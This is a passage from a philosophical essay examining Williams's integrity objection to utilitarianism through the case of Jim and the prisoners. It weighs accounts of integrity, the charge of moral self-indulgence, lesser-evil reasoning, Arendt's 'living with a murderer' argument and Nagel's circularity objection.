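The account also fits poorly with how people use the word "integrity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who strongly disagrees with the Pope about the role of women in the Church but still considers him a man of integrity. Calling him that is a way of disagreeing with him without attacking his character. Nobody could say this if integrity required correct moral views.

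### Giving up commitment

Venkatesh defends utilitarianism but concedes much more to Williams. He agrees that a utilitarian cannot have commitments, and he concludes that we should do without them. As he interprets Williams, a committed person cannot regard his project as *dispensable*. He might abandon it in a terrible emergency, but he is not ordinarily willing to consider doing so. A utilitarian has to consider every option, so he regards all his projects as dispensable.

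Venkatesh argues that several milder principles have the same effect:

- We ought at least to consider saving people near us from serious and urgent danger.
- If we use other people for our projects, we should sometimes be prepared to give those projects up for their sake. (He adapts this from Derek Parfit.)
- If our actions contribute to the social processes that produce an injustice, we share a responsibility to work against it. (This comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young.)

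These principles apply widely because our projects depend on strangers. A birdwatcher needs a coat and binoculars that other people made, and anyone who follows fashion relies on garment workers who may be badly paid and unsafe. Venkatesh argues that people who accept any one of the principles have to regard their own projects as dispensable, and so cannot object to utilitarianism for requiring the same. He also turns the charge of alienation around, arguing that someone who will not even think about giving up a project for other people's sake has shut them out of his thoughts and is alienated from them.

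The argument about garment workers is unnecessary in Jim's case, where twenty people are in urgent danger a few yards away. Venkatesh is right to the extent that it would be a fault in Jim if his commitment stopped him from even considering the captain's offer.

But being willing to consider giving up a commitment is very different from having to give it up whenever the calculation comes out slightly against it. Suppose that killing a healthy man with forty years to live would save a stranger with forty-one. Side effects aside, a utilitarian has to kill him. None of the three principles requires this, and someone who would do it has no commitment against killing in any ordinary sense. A person can have a serious commitment and still accept that a great enough evil would override it, just as a devoted husband can imagine things his wife might do that would make him leave.

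Venkatesh considers a similar reply, that commitments may be dispensable as long as they are not dispensable for *utilitarian* reasons. He answers that this reduces the integrity objection to the general complaint that utilitarians have the wrong view of moral reasons. But the reply about the healthy man concerns how much it takes to override a commitment, and doesn't depend on a view about which reasons can override it. It makes Williams's objection more modest and, I think, harder to answer. It also explains how Williams could accept the objection and still think that Jim should probably shoot, since nineteen lives are far more than one extra year.

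### The committed Nazi

Suppose someone begs a Nazi official to let a Jewish family escape, and the official refuses because he sincerely believes that letting them go would betray everything he lives by. If integrity means acting from one's deepest commitments, he has integrity, and he is giving the same kind of reason as Jim. But his sincerity does nothing to justify sending the family to their deaths.

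The problem already arises in Jim's story, because Pedro may have commitments too. If he has given his life to the regime, sparing the villagers could alienate him from his actions just as shooting one could alienate Jim. Williams asked how a man could come to see a project he has built his life around as dispensable. A man whose project is murder should see it that way.

Some philosophers accept that a Nazi could have integrity. Mark Halfon defines integrity as a commitment to doing what is best, combined with concern for consistency, evidence and the relevant moral considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admits that a Nazi bent on genocide could in principle meet this definition, though he thinks it very unlikely. Others restrict integrity to people whose moral outlook is at least intelligible and defensible, even if mistaken, which rules out the Nazi but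 not, for example, the Pope.

Lynne McFall distinguishes personal integrity from moral integrity. She describes a lover of literature who is prepared to kill people to stop them burning books. She thinks we might grant him personal integrity because he stands by what he believes, but we would not call him a model of moral integrity.

All of these proposals face the same difficulty in Jim's case. If anyone with deep enough convictions can have integrity, then having it justifies nothing. If only people with decent convictions can have it, then the justification comes from the decency of the conviction. Jim's hatred of killing is certainly more decent than the official's hatred of Jews. But to know whether it justifies refusing here, we need to know what is wrong with killing a man who is about to die anyway and whose death would save nineteen others, and an answer is not correct just because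 Jim has built his life around it.

Williams might have been less troubled by this than his critics. He held that people have reason to do something only if it connects in some way with what they already care about. If that is right, an official who cared about nothing that counted against genocide would have no reason to stop carrying it out, though everyone else would still have good reason to stop him. A commitment could then give someone a reason to act without giving other people any reason to accept what he does. This doesn't help Jim much, because he would have to face the prisoners, who might have no reason to accept his refusal.

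Commitments may still matter among decent people. A lifelong pacifist who could not bring himself to shoot might be easier to forgive than a man who had never thought much about killing and did not want to be involved. But one can forgive the pacifist and still think he made the wrong choice.

### What rival accounts of integrity imply for Jim

So far integrity has mostly meant fidelity to one's deepest commitments, but philosophers disagree about this definition. Miller notes in *Integrity* that some consider it purely a matter of consistency, others connect it mainly with identity, and others build moral requirements into it. Cheshire Calhoun, in *Standing for Something* (1995), distinguished three common pictures of integrity and argued for a fourth.

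On the first picture, a person of integrity has an *integrated self*. Harry Frankfurt's work on the will provides a model. People have desires about their desires, as when a student who wants to go to a party wishes she wanted to study instead. Frankfurt calls someone *wholehearted* if they decide without reservation which desires to endorse. Jim wants the nineteen to live and wants not to kill. If integrity is wholeheartedness, he can have it whether he kills or refuses, as long as he fully endorses his choice.

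This view makes integrity too easy for some people, such as a car salesman who is wholeheartedly devoted to making money and lies to every customer. It is also too demanding of Jim, because if he shoots while part of him still objects, he counts as less integrated than a man who shoots without any qualms. Calhoun argued that wholeheartedness can undermine integrity when someone achieves it by ignoring real claims on him, and the man Jim shoots surely has such a claim on Jim.

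The second picture is Williams's, in which integrity is fidelity to the commitments that give a person his identity. Its implications for Jim depend on his biography. If not killing is central to who he is, he loses his integrity by shooting. But if he has never thought about killing and has built his life around botany, shooting hardly threatens his integrity, which seems odd given that he would be killing someone. People can also be wrong about their own commitments. Jim might sincerely believe he is committed to peace, then discover in the square that he has only ever disliked unpleasantness.

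The third picture, *clean hands*, fits the words "I will not be a killer of innocents" best. It holds that a person of integrity keeps to certain bottom-line principles about what he will take part in, whatever the consequences. If Jim's principles rule out killing innocent people, he refuses, even if a thousand lives depend on it. But having such principles is no evidence that they are right. Williams did not hold this view. The picture also does not distinguish Jim's prisoner from the sixth victim, although the case for refusing is much stronger with the sixth victim.

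Calhoun objects that all three pictures make integrity a private matter, whereas she regards it as a social virtue. None of us can be sure how to live, so we have to work it out together, and a person of integrity treats his own best judgment as something that should matter to the others. He does not lie about it, hide it or recant it under pressure. He also properly respects other people's judgment, which Calhoun thinks fanatics fail to do.

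On this account, what Jim should do depends on what he honestly believes. If he believes he ought to shoot but refuses because he can't face it or worries about what people at home will say, he fails to stand by his judgment. If he believes killing the man would be wrong but shoots because the captain expects it, he fails in the same way. Either choice can show integrity, and Jim should be able to explain his choice to the people it affects.

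The prisoners have judgments of their own, and they are begging Jim to accept the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Calhoun's account leaves "proper respect" unclear, because people we admire for their integrity often hold out against everyone around them. Respect cannot mean always giving way. But if Jim refused, he would be overruling the people whose lives are at stake, including the one he would have to kill, rather than resisting a bullying majority. If he could tell them only that he is not the sort of person who shoots people, he would be treating his own judgment as the only one that counts.

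## The charge of moral self-indulgence

If the only reason Jim can give the prisoners for refusing is the sort of person he is, they may suspect that he is thinking mainly about himself. Perhaps he has always enjoyed believing that he could never hurt anybody, and he can keep that belief only if he refuses to shoot.

On this interpretation, Jim lets nineteen other people die to keep his self-image clean. The twentieth man dies whether or not Jim refuses, so the refusal benefits only Jim, who keeps a good opinion of himself that he no longer deserves.

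Jonathan Glover, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, made a charge of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought that when people keep their hands clean in such cases, others usually suffer for it, and he criticised a "possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue. He illustrated this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman has died and is in a lake of fire. She once gave a beggar an onion, so God lets her guardian angel use the onion to pull her out. Other sinners grab hold, hoping to be pulled out too. The onion breaks when she kicks them away, shouting that it is hers.

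### First-order and reflexive motives

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams first asked what the charge adds to the utilitarian's other complaints. If "self-indulgent" only meant that Jim had moral reasons for refusing to do what is best overall, the charge would restate the disagreement in ruder terms. But critics use it to persuade people who are not utilitarians, so they must mean a fault that such people already recognise. Williams took this fault to be a kind of motive.

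A person can reject the utilitarian answer without being morally self-indulgent. Suppose a man dies bravely doing what he believes is his duty, in a project that was never worth the risk. He may have been foolish, but hardly anyone would call him self-indulgent, partly because he lost his own life.

A utilitarian can also be morally self-indulgent. Williams imagined someone who abandons a person who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare. Suppose he leaves his sick brother without help so that he can give more to famine relief. This might be the right choice, and it isn't suspicious that he doesn't know the people he helps, since someone who works to protect future generations from radiation doesn't know them either. But we might come to suspect that he doesn't care much about the famine victims and cares mainly about being a man who does. He would then be as self-indulgent as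 Glover accuses Jim of being.

A *first-order* motive is directed at the world or at other people, and a *reflexive* motive is directed at one's own character or self-image. Williams uses the example of Tristan, who in legend loves Isolde, the wife of his king. A man in this position might do something disastrous out of love for Isolde, or because he sees himself as a great Tristan, in which case almost any unavailable woman could take her place. Even selfish people can differ in this way. One takes the largest share because he wants it, and another because he likes to think of himself as ruthless. Williams thought the second was unlikely to be nicer but might be "a bit grander".

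The reflexive motive also changes what people do. Someone who wants to help a friend in debt will try to find out what the friend needs, which may be a small loan that nobody else hears about. Someone who wants to be generous may prefer to give a large present at a party. Williams traced the difference to what pleases each of them. The first is pleased by the thought of how things will be for the friend, and the second by the thought of having expressed his own generosity.

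It is much harder to tell which motive is at work in a real person, and Williams did not claim otherwise. He noted that people may need some self-esteem to acquire good first-order motives. The effect of thinking about one's own virtue also depends on the virtue. A frightened man may find it easier to be brave if he reminds himself that he has been brave before, but someone who often thinks about how modest he is will probably not stay modest for long.

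### What a generous person thinks about

A person can think about character without being self-indulgent. Suppose a shy man's neighbour has just lost her husband. He doesn't know what to do, so he asks himself what a generous person would do, and he takes her dinner. Williams found this an odd way to deliberate and compared it to an early stage of moral development. But the man is not self-indulgent, because he is thinking about an imaginary person's generosity and takes no pride in it.

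People who are already generous do not usually deliberate this way, and they do not start from the premise "I am a generous person". Some of them lack the concept of generosity, and others have it but never apply it to themselves. Williams doubted that even "he needs help" or "I ought to help" distinguishes their thinking, since ungenerous people can have both thoughts. He suggested that the basic thought is closer to "I want to help".

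Williams denied that integrity is a virtue, though he thought it admirable. A generous person acts from generosity, but a person of integrity acts from whatever he cares about most deeply and does not need integrity as an extra motive. If integrity were a motive, it would have to come with a characteristic thought, and that thought could only be about the person himself. For the same reason, Williams thought that nobody can teach a child integrity directly. Parents can only help the child to care about something and to develop the strength to live by it.

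Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, goes further and interprets integrity in Williams as simply part of being an agent. Anyone whose motives are his own and last over time has it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay on self-indulgence, where Williams calls integrity an admirable property and says that it also requires the virtues that enable people to act on their deepest motives. But on both accounts, "I must preserve my integrity" is a poor reason for Jim to give.

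The integrity objection in Smart and Williams does not require Jim to cite his own integrity as a reason. A philosopher can observe that utilitarian deliberation would damage Jim's integrity while Jim himself thinks only about the man against the wall. Similarly, a psychologist might find that visiting friends is good for the visitor's health, but that would be a strange reason to visit a friend in hospital.

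Glover mocked a Jim who gets this wrong. This Jim read an article by Bernard Williams before travelling to South America, and now believes he should keep his integrity even if it means nineteen more deaths. Glover thought the story of the onion fitted him perfectly. Williams could agree, because this Jim has turned integrity into a motive. Glover contrasted him with a Jim who says that he just can't bring himself to shoot. He thought this second Jim had a splendid character trait, but that it had too strong a hold on him.

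Glover still thought that the second Jim was making the wrong decision. He argued that we often admire people for qualities such as loyalty or a horror of killing, and then mistakenly infer that whatever they do out of these qualities must be right. The charge of self-indulgence is therefore much less useful to a utilitarian than it seems. It might show that the first Jim has a bad motive, but to show that the second should shoot, the utilitarian still has to appeal to the nineteen lives he would save.

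### "Not through me"

Some people who refuse to take part in an evil admit that it will happen anyway, but insist that it will not happen through them. Glover called this the *Solzhenitsyn principle*, after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Solzhenitsyn wrote in his *Nobel Lecture* that an ordinary brave man's rule is to let the lie come into the world and even rule it, "only not through me" (Solzhenitsyn Center translation).

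Solzhenitsyn was talking about lies, which makes his case different from Jim's. Someone in a dictatorship who refuses to repeat official lies does not usually cause more lying, and the authorities punish him rather than a bystander. Jim's refusal leads to more deaths, and the people who die are others. Glover noted that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance probably did enough good to justify the risk even by a consequentialist's standards. Solzhenitsyn also regarded refusing to take part in lies as the least that people can do, and he called on writers to go further and defeat them.

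Glover had a further objection to applying the principle to Jim. If Jim could either shoot one prisoner or stand by while a soldier shot the same man, someone who accepts the principle would think it much worse to shoot him, although Jim foresees the same death either way. Glover thought this relied on a doubtful moral distinction between acts and omissions. Whether or not he was right to doubt it, his objection is to the principle and would apply even if Jim had no vanity.

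Williams denied that "not through me" is a principle. He agreed that it is reflexive, since it refers to the speaker, but he thought the words express no motive of their own. If Jim is determined not to shoot the man himself, he must have some other motive, and whether he is being morally self-indulgent depends on what that motive is.

A man who refuses to kill might be moved by fear of pollution, a feeling that killing would leave a stain on him. Frightened people often wish they could do what they fear, as when someone who is terrified of water sees a child drowning. Williams suspected that fear of pollution is different, or at least more complicated, and a man who fears the stain may be glad that he does. He can be accused of cowardice. His fear also seems to depend on the belief that the killing would be wrong. Thomas Nagel raised this objection to explaining the prohibition on killing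 innocents by moral purity.

Jim might also refuse out of pride. A proud Jim could shoot the prisoner without much difficulty, but he will not let a captain pressure him into it by creating a reason to do it. This can be admirable when only the proud man suffers for it. Here the captain has created the reason by threatening twenty innocent people, and their interests are just as real as if the danger had arisen by chance. Williams thought that pride alone would be too arbitrary a motive in such a case.

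Or Jim may refuse to be coerced because he already has strong objections to the act, such as horror at what he would be doing to the man. He then says "not through me" because he knows that he is refusing and that others will go ahead. Mentioning himself in this way is not vain.

### Three men who refuse in the same words

Three Jims might all tell the captain that the killing will not happen through them. The first is already picturing how he will tell the story at home. The second believes that killing would defile him. The third looks at the man he would have to shoot and is appalled at the thought of doing that to him.

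One way to tell them apart is to change the situation so that each can have what he cares about and still shoot:

- The first man learns that the villagers will celebrate whoever saves the nineteen, and that newspapers will call him a hero. If this gives him an even better picture of himself, he has lost his reason to refuse.
- The second man meets a priest who can perform a rite of purification afterwards. If he believes in the rite, he can shoot.
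- The third man is unmoved by the newspapers and the priest. But if one of the prisoners steps forward, says that he is old and ill, and asks Jim to shoot him so that the others can live, this bears directly on what troubles him.

The third man may still refuse, but he is the only one of the three whose reason is about the prisoner, so he has to take seriously what the prisoner wants. Since the prisoners are begging Jim to accept, the third man has particular difficulty justifying his refusal even though his motive is the best, unless the captain asks him to shoot someone who does not want to be the one shot. He would not have that difficulty in justifying a refusal to shoot the sixth victim.

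It is also unclear exactly what the third man wants. He cannot simply want this prisoner not to be shot, because Pedro will shoot him anyway. He must want not to be the one who shoots him, and a critic will say that he is thinking about himself after all.

But wanting to do something, or not to do it, is different from wanting something for oneself. The thought "I want to help" is generous even though it mentions the person who has it. Marshall quotes Williams's remark that the trouble with an egoist is not that his desires are his own, but "that all his desires are for things for him". A mother who wants to comfort her crying son herself, and would be disappointed to find that a nurse had already done it, need not be admiring herself as a mother. She has a relationship with the boy that the nurse does not have. Likewise, shooting the prisoner would put Jim in a relation to him that Jim would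 not be in if Pedro did it.

A critic can ask why it should matter so much that Jim would be the killer when the man dies either way. If Jim can answer only that he wants a clean record, the charge of self-indulgence stands. If he says that he would wrong the man by killing him, he meets the charge, but he still has to show that the killing would be a wrong, and one serious enough to justify letting nineteen others die.

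A bad motive also does not make a refusal wrong. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, a man who refuses out of vanity does the right thing for a bad reason.

### Acting from an ideal

Williams's distinction may be too harsh on people who use an image of themselves to behave better. In *Motivation by Ideal*, Velleman (2002) argues that acting from an ideal is like a game of make-believe. He starts from his experience of learning Tae Kwon Do with his wife. He regularly kicked her in the head, which was padded, but he had no wish to hurt her. He was acting out a story about fighting off an attacker, and the story gave him an outlet for real aggression.

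One of Velleman's colleagues gave up smoking in a similar way. Each time he wanted a cigarette, smoking it seemed worthwhile because he could always quit afterwards. If he had weighed the costs and benefits every time, he would never have quit. So he stopped thinking of himself as a smoker, although he was still addicted. For a smoker, withdrawal symptoms lead naturally to a relapse, but someone who imagines that he doesn't smoke sees them as just odd irritations. The colleague got so carried away with the pretence that he eventually became a non-smoker.

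A self-image could prevent a killing in the same way. Suppose a soldier whose friend has just died is tempted to shoot a captured enemy. He might stop himself by thinking that he is not someone who shoots prisoners, even if at that moment he is. It would be unfair to call this self-indulgent, because he uses the image to resist a desire for revenge that he would be better off without, just as the smoker used his to resist a craving.

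If Jim used the same method, he would keep nineteen people's lives out of his mind. Velleman accepts that someone who acts out an ideal becomes insensitive to some of the real reasons that apply to him, and may act irrationally as a result. This is harmless or even useful when the reasons are cravings, but dangerous when they are other people's reasons. As a safeguard, Velleman says, people absorbed in make-believe rely on their other motives to hold them back or interrupt the game, as when a fighter who has drawn a drop of blood at once kneels with his back to his opponent. If Jim is carried away by his own noble refusal, the prisoners' begging ought to interrupt him.

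Velleman agrees with Williams that imitating a generous person is not yet generosity, though it may be a way of learning it. But he makes an exception for Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will to be universal laws. He interprets it as an ideal image of a person who is moved by that same ideal. Someone who imitates that person is already moved by the ideal, so he is not pretending. On this reading, acting on an image of oneself can be part of morality instead of a substitute for it. Williams rejected the Kantian view that genuine moral motivation always involves being conscious of that motivation. Even if Velleman is right about the ideal, Jim would still have to work out whether a person who lived up to it would refuse.

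### Concern for one's own integrity

The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a different defence of self-concern, which Ridge (2001) sets out and answers in *Agent-neutral Consequentialism from the Inside-out*. Darwall distinguished two ways of building a moral theory. On the *outside-in* approach, we first decide which outcomes are good and then value people's integrity for what it contributes to them. On the *inside-out* approach, we start with a virtuous person's concern for her own integrity and use it to work out which outcomes are good. She has a special concern for her integrity simply because it is hers. Consequentialists seem unable to allow this, since they think everyone's integrity matters equally. Ridge argues that they can meet this challenge.

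It matters a great deal what this special concern is about. It could be about how her actions affect her character. Darwall complained that consequentialists give a person's own character no more importance in her decisions than anyone else's. But if Jim refuses because killing might harden him, he is putting his own character before nineteen people's lives, and before Pedro's character too. This looks like self-indulgence even if he is sincere and doesn't admire himself at all.

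Or she could be concerned to act only on principles she can endorse after careful reflection. Ridge concludes that this is not narcissistic. Like Calhoun, he expects people to take the judgment of others seriously without always giving way to it, since someone who gave no weight to reasonable objections would be dogmatic. If Jim has this concern, he examines himself to find out whether his principles are right. It would be unfair to call that vanity, but the concern does not favour refusing. He might listen to the prisoners, think it over and conclude that he can endorse only a principle that requires him to shoot.

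### Moral purity and the lesser evil

Hill (2012), in *Moral purity and the lesser evil* (first published in 1983), points out that in a morally perfect world nobody would have to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. His real-world example is Harry Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman apparently saw the bombing as an evil that would save far more people than it killed, and blamed Japan's leaders for forcing the choice on him.

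Garcia Gibson (2018), in *Two views on political lesser evil*, borrows Hill's names for the two extreme positions. A *purist* thinks that we must never do evil, even to prevent a much greater evil. A *pragmatist* thinks that we may always do the lesser evil, and even that we must. Purism is very hard to believe, since it forbids telling a small lie to save someone from a murderer. Hill took a position in between, and gave four reasons for limiting how often people must do the lesser evil.

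Two of these concern what people want their actions to express. We want to treat others with respect and care, which we cannot do when we harm them, and we want our actions to fit our deepest values. Hill concluded that we should do the lesser evil only when it prevents a *substantially* greater one.

Garcia Gibson replies that both desires also count against refusing, because a person who stands by shows no care for the victims of the greater evil and fails to express the value that each individual's life matters. Refusing compromises his integrity even more than killing would, since it allows the greater evil. This is a good reply to someone who refuses because he values human life, but it is less effective if Jim's commitment is specifically that *he* should not kill. We also still have to decide how bad the killing is. Garcia Gibson, though a pragmatist about politics, thinks that violating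 one person's right to life cannot be justified if it saves only five others, so on his view killing the sixth victim would not be the lesser evil.

Hill's other two reasons concern what people need and have little to do with expressing values. First, people need to know roughly what their responsibilities are so that they can plan their lives, which they could not do if they were always on call to prevent evil by any means. Second, they need relationships based on nearly unconditional commitments. A husband's promise never to beat or kill his wife would be worth little to her if he made an exception for preventing something worse elsewhere. Garcia Gibson accepts both reasons in private life, but argues that politicians give up this protection when they take the job.

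Neither reason involves admiring oneself, so a person can want to avoid doing evil without being vain. But they do not help Jim much. Accepting a single offer in a town he will never visit again would not put him on call for the rest of his life, and the prisoners could hardly feel betrayed by an exception that they are begging him to make. The sixth victim could feel betrayed, because he has to live among people who might kill him as soon as his death became useful to others, and he has good reason to want a firmer commitment from them.

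## Refusing to live with a murderer

People can dread becoming wrongdoers without wanting to admire themselves. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought this was true of the few Germans who refused to take part in Nazi crimes. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she wrote that they refused to murder less because they were obeying a commandment than "because they were unwilling to live together with a murderer—themselves". In Williams's terms this is a reflexive motive, and Arendt did not disguise it. She traced it back to Socrates.

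### Doing wrong and suffering it

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates maintains that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it. He tells Callicles, who admires power, that Callicles will be in discord with himself all his life unless he can refute this. Socrates would rather have his lyre out of tune, or have any number of people contradict him, than have "internal discord and contradiction in my own single self" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Callicles replies that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it only by convention, not by nature.

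The dialogue offers two reasons for Socrates' claim. In one, the soul is like the body. Wrongdoing makes it sick, punishment is its medicine, and after death a judge examines each naked soul for the scars of its crimes. Arendt, in her lectures *Some Questions of Moral Philosophy*, thought this reason was probably Plato's invention. She found Socrates' own reason in the remark about the lyre. That reason convinces nobody in the dialogue, and she thought Socrates knew he could not prove it to people who did not already see it.

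In an essay on civil disobedience collected in *Crises of the Republic*, Arendt points out that Socrates meant it was better *for him* to suffer wrong than to do it. Jim's choice is different because the prisoners, not Jim, will suffer if he refuses to do wrong. We may admire a man who would starve rather than steal a loaf of bread, but we would admire him much less if he let his children starve for the same reason. Even if Socrates is right, Jim needs a further argument to show that his doing wrong is worse than *other people's* suffering it.

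### The companion nobody can leave

Socrates calls himself one, yet he worries about being out of tune with himself, which takes at least two voices. Arendt explained this with the help of another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates describes thinking as a silent conversation. The mind asks itself questions and answers them until both sides agree. Anyone who thinks is therefore "two-in-one", as Arendt put it. Her argument then goes roughly as follows:

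1. Thinking is a conversation with oneself.
2. I can walk away from other people if we fall out, but I cannot walk away from myself.
3. If I murder someone, I will have a murderer for company whenever I think.
4. Nobody wants to live with a murderer, even if he would like what he could gain by murdering.
5. So if I am in the habit of thinking, I have a reason not to murder, however much I would gain and however well I could hide it.

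A murderer who hides his crime from others still has to live with knowing what he did. He could try to forget it, and Arendt thought forgetting was the safest way for a criminal to escape punishment. But he would have to stop thinking about what he had done, and she believed that people who refuse to think and remember give up what makes them persons.

The memory-erasing drug from Jim's case is a problem for this argument. It would remove only one memory and leave his ability to think intact, so his conversation with himself could continue undisturbed. If he cares only about that conversation, he can shoot and take the drug. But people who do not want to marry a murderer want more than to avoid finding out that they have. Jim may similarly object to *being* a murderer, whether or not he would know it. His objection is then more serious, but the inner conversation no longer explains it.

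### The people who refused

Arendt had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the official who organised the transport of Jews to the camps, and she wanted to know why a few people had behaved differently. She had more confidence in doubters and sceptics, who were used to making up their own minds, and did not think the few had firmer principles than their neighbours. In her view, respectable people with firm principles were the first to give in, and they exchanged one set of values for another as easily as table manners.

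Arendt thought the refusers asked themselves whether they could still live in peace with themselves after doing certain things. They decided to do nothing, though they did not expect this to improve the world. Some chose to die when the regime tried to force them to take part. Arendt offers this as her own interpretation and does not quote any of the refusers, so it is weak evidence of their motives, and they may have been thinking about the victims.

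After the war, many officials who had stayed in their posts under a murderous government claimed that they had done so to prevent something worse. They accused the people who withdrew of shirking their responsibilities and thinking only of "the salvation of their precious souls", which is again the charge of moral self-indulgence.

Arendt replied mainly that people who accept a lesser evil very quickly forget that they chose an evil. The Nazis also used the lesser-evil argument. They introduced their measures against the Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

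A utilitarian can agree with all of this, because an evil that leads to a series of greater ones is not the lesser evil. But Jim has received a single offer, and he knows what will happen if he declines it.

Arendt also mentions a stricter view that does not depend on such effects. Someone had told her that, according to the Talmud, a community must not surrender one man even if its security depends on doing so. She gives no argument for this rule. The rule seems to fit the case of the sixth victim better than that of Jim's prisoner, since the man it protects is presumably safe until his neighbours hand him over.

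### Why Jim's case is different

The officials could at least claim to have prevented something worse, but nobody could claim that the killings themselves did so. Arendt emphasised that the Nazis killed harmless people for no military or other useful purpose, even when this damaged their own war effort. Someone who refused to take part was therefore not giving up a chance to save others by killing. A utilitarian would have wanted as many people as possible to refuse, and Arendt observed that a regime could not survive if enough people withdrew their support.

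One kind of refusal does conflict with the utilitarian calculation. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot a family, threatens to execute him if he refuses, and has another man ready to take his place. The family will die either way, so his refusal only adds his own death to theirs. Unless his example inspires others, a utilitarian has to tell him to shoot. Most of us would admire him for refusing, and it would be absurd to call him self-indulgent. This example is probably the strongest support for the view that "I will not be a murderer" can be a good reason to refuse even when refusing means one more person dies.

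But refusing costs the soldier his own life, as in Socrates' comparison. Arendt quotes the writer Mary McCarthy, who said that if a man points a gun at you and says he will kill you unless you kill your friend, he is only tempting you. The captain does not tempt Jim in this way, because he threatens nothing that belongs to Jim. If Jim faced the firing squad himself, he could decide that he would rather die than shoot. It is much harder to see how he could decide this for nineteen other people who are begging him to shoot.

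Arendt defended the refusers against the charge of irresponsibility by arguing that people can be responsible for the world only if they have some political power. Those who are completely powerless have a valid excuse. Jim does not have this excuse, because the captain has given him the power to save nineteen people.

Jim would also have to ask Arendt's question about both of his options. Her refusers could compare living with a murderer to living with someone who had kept out of it. Jim has to compare living with a man who shot a prisoner to living with a man who heard twenty people beg for help and let them all die. He may be unable to live with either, in which case he can't use the question to decide.

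### Nagel's circularity objection

Even the soldier's refusal leaves open what makes murder wrong. Thomas Nagel took up this problem during the Vietnam War. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, gives a qualified defence of what he calls *absolutism*, the view that some acts, including murder, are wrong whatever the consequences. He notes that critics often suspect absolutists of caring most about keeping their own hands clean. He concedes that this would be open to the charge of self-indulgence, since nobody has an obvious right to put the purity of his soul above the lives of large numbers of people. But he argues that purity cannot be what the prohibition on murder is based on:

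1. Suppose that the basic reason not to commit murder is that it would cost me my moral purity.
2. An act can cost me my moral purity only if there is already something wrong with it.
3. So murder can cost me my moral purity only if there is already something wrong with murder.
4. Whatever is already wrong with murder must be something other than my loss of purity.
5. Therefore, my loss of purity is not the basic reason.

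Cheating at chess is a simpler example. Someone might say that he never cheats because he does not want to be a cheat. But if there were nothing wrong with cheating, being a cheat would be no worse than being left-handed. What is wrong with it is that the cheat deceives his opponent and spoils the game. (Nagel adds that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his integrity, because an act that is justified preserves it.)

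The objection applies directly to Arendt's formula, because a murderer is someone who kills *wrongly*. If Jim ought to shoot, he will afterwards have to live with a man who did something terrible to save nineteen people, but not with a murderer. So before he can use the formula, he needs to know whether the shooting would be murder, which is what he is trying to find out.

He could avoid the circle by saying that he refuses to live with a *killer*, which he would certainly be. But this works only because "killer" leaves out whether the killing was wrong. A policewoman who shoots a gunman to protect a classroom of children is also a killer, and she has no reason to refuse to live with herself.

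Arendt might instead have rejected the second premise. In her lectures on moral philosophy, she says that the criterion of right and wrong ultimately depends "on what I decide with regard to myself", not on custom or anyone's command. Perhaps, then, an act is wrong *because* I could not live with myself after doing it.

Judging an act by whether the person could live with herself afterwards gives the wrong answer in some cases. A woman who grew up in a strict sect may feel that she could never live with herself if she left her violent husband, but that does not make it wrong to leave. By that test, a man who could murder and sleep soundly would also be doing nothing wrong, which Arendt did not believe. She approved when the judges in Jerusalem refused to treat Eichmann as a mere cog in a machine, and being at peace with himself would have been no defence.

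### What the objection leaves standing

Nagel shows that the thought about oneself cannot create the reason against murder, but it can still help someone notice that reason. Imagine a clerk whose superiors tell him to draw up a list of Jewish families for deportation. The order is legal, his colleagues approve, and someone else will write the list if he does not. He may have grown used to these excuses. If he imagines himself ten years later as the man who wrote the list, they may suddenly seem feeble, and this thought about himself may help him see what he would be doing to the families.

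This check on one's judgment can fail, as it does for the woman in the sect. It probably works best for people surrounded by bad excuses. Jim has a strong reason to shoot, not an excuse, and picturing himself afterwards does not make the nineteen men matter any less.

The thought can also give people the strength to act on what they already know. The soldier may know that shooting the family is wrong and still be too frightened to refuse. The idea of spending the rest of his life with the man who shot them could lead him to refuse. Arendt makes a similar point about Socrates in *Truth and Politics* (1967). She says that he could not prove his claim about doing and suffering wrong even to his friends, but persuaded people by example when he refused to escape his death sentence.

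Finally, the thought that he would be a wrongdoer does not give Jim an extra reason to refuse to kill the prisoner. A decent person who believes that an act would wrong someone usually cares both about the victim and about not being the one who wronged him, but the second concern depends on the first. If the wrong to the prisoner is not serious enough to justify letting nineteen others die, Jim cannot make up the difference by adding that he would be a wrongdoer, because he would be counting the same wrong twice.

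The basic reason must therefore involve the victim. Nagel tentatively suggests that if we treat someone horribly, we must be able to justify it to *him*, not just to the world at large. A rescuer can tell a man on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others," but a torturer cannot say anything comparable to his prisoner.

On this test, Jim might have something to say to the man he shoots, who was going to die anyway and begged Jim to accept. He could tell the sixth victim only that other people need him dead. Nagel might still call Jim's act murder, since he defines murder as the deliberate killing of the harmless and counts prisoners among them, though he allows that in extreme circumstances one may have no choice but to do something terrible.

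### Murderers who live with themselves comfortably

Arendt's argument also assumes that nobody wants to live with a murderer, but some murderers do not seem to mind. She knew this, and in her lectures she mentions men in the Third Reich who took part in mass murder yet had impeccable family lives and spent their free time reading Hölderlin and listening to Bach.

Her explanation was that these men did not think. A man can enjoy poetry and music without ever talking things over with himself, and if he never does, he doesn't have to face the murderer he has become. She believed that the greatest evildoers do not remember what they did because they never gave it any thought. In *The Life of the Mind*, she blames the greater part of evil on people who never chose between good and evil at all.

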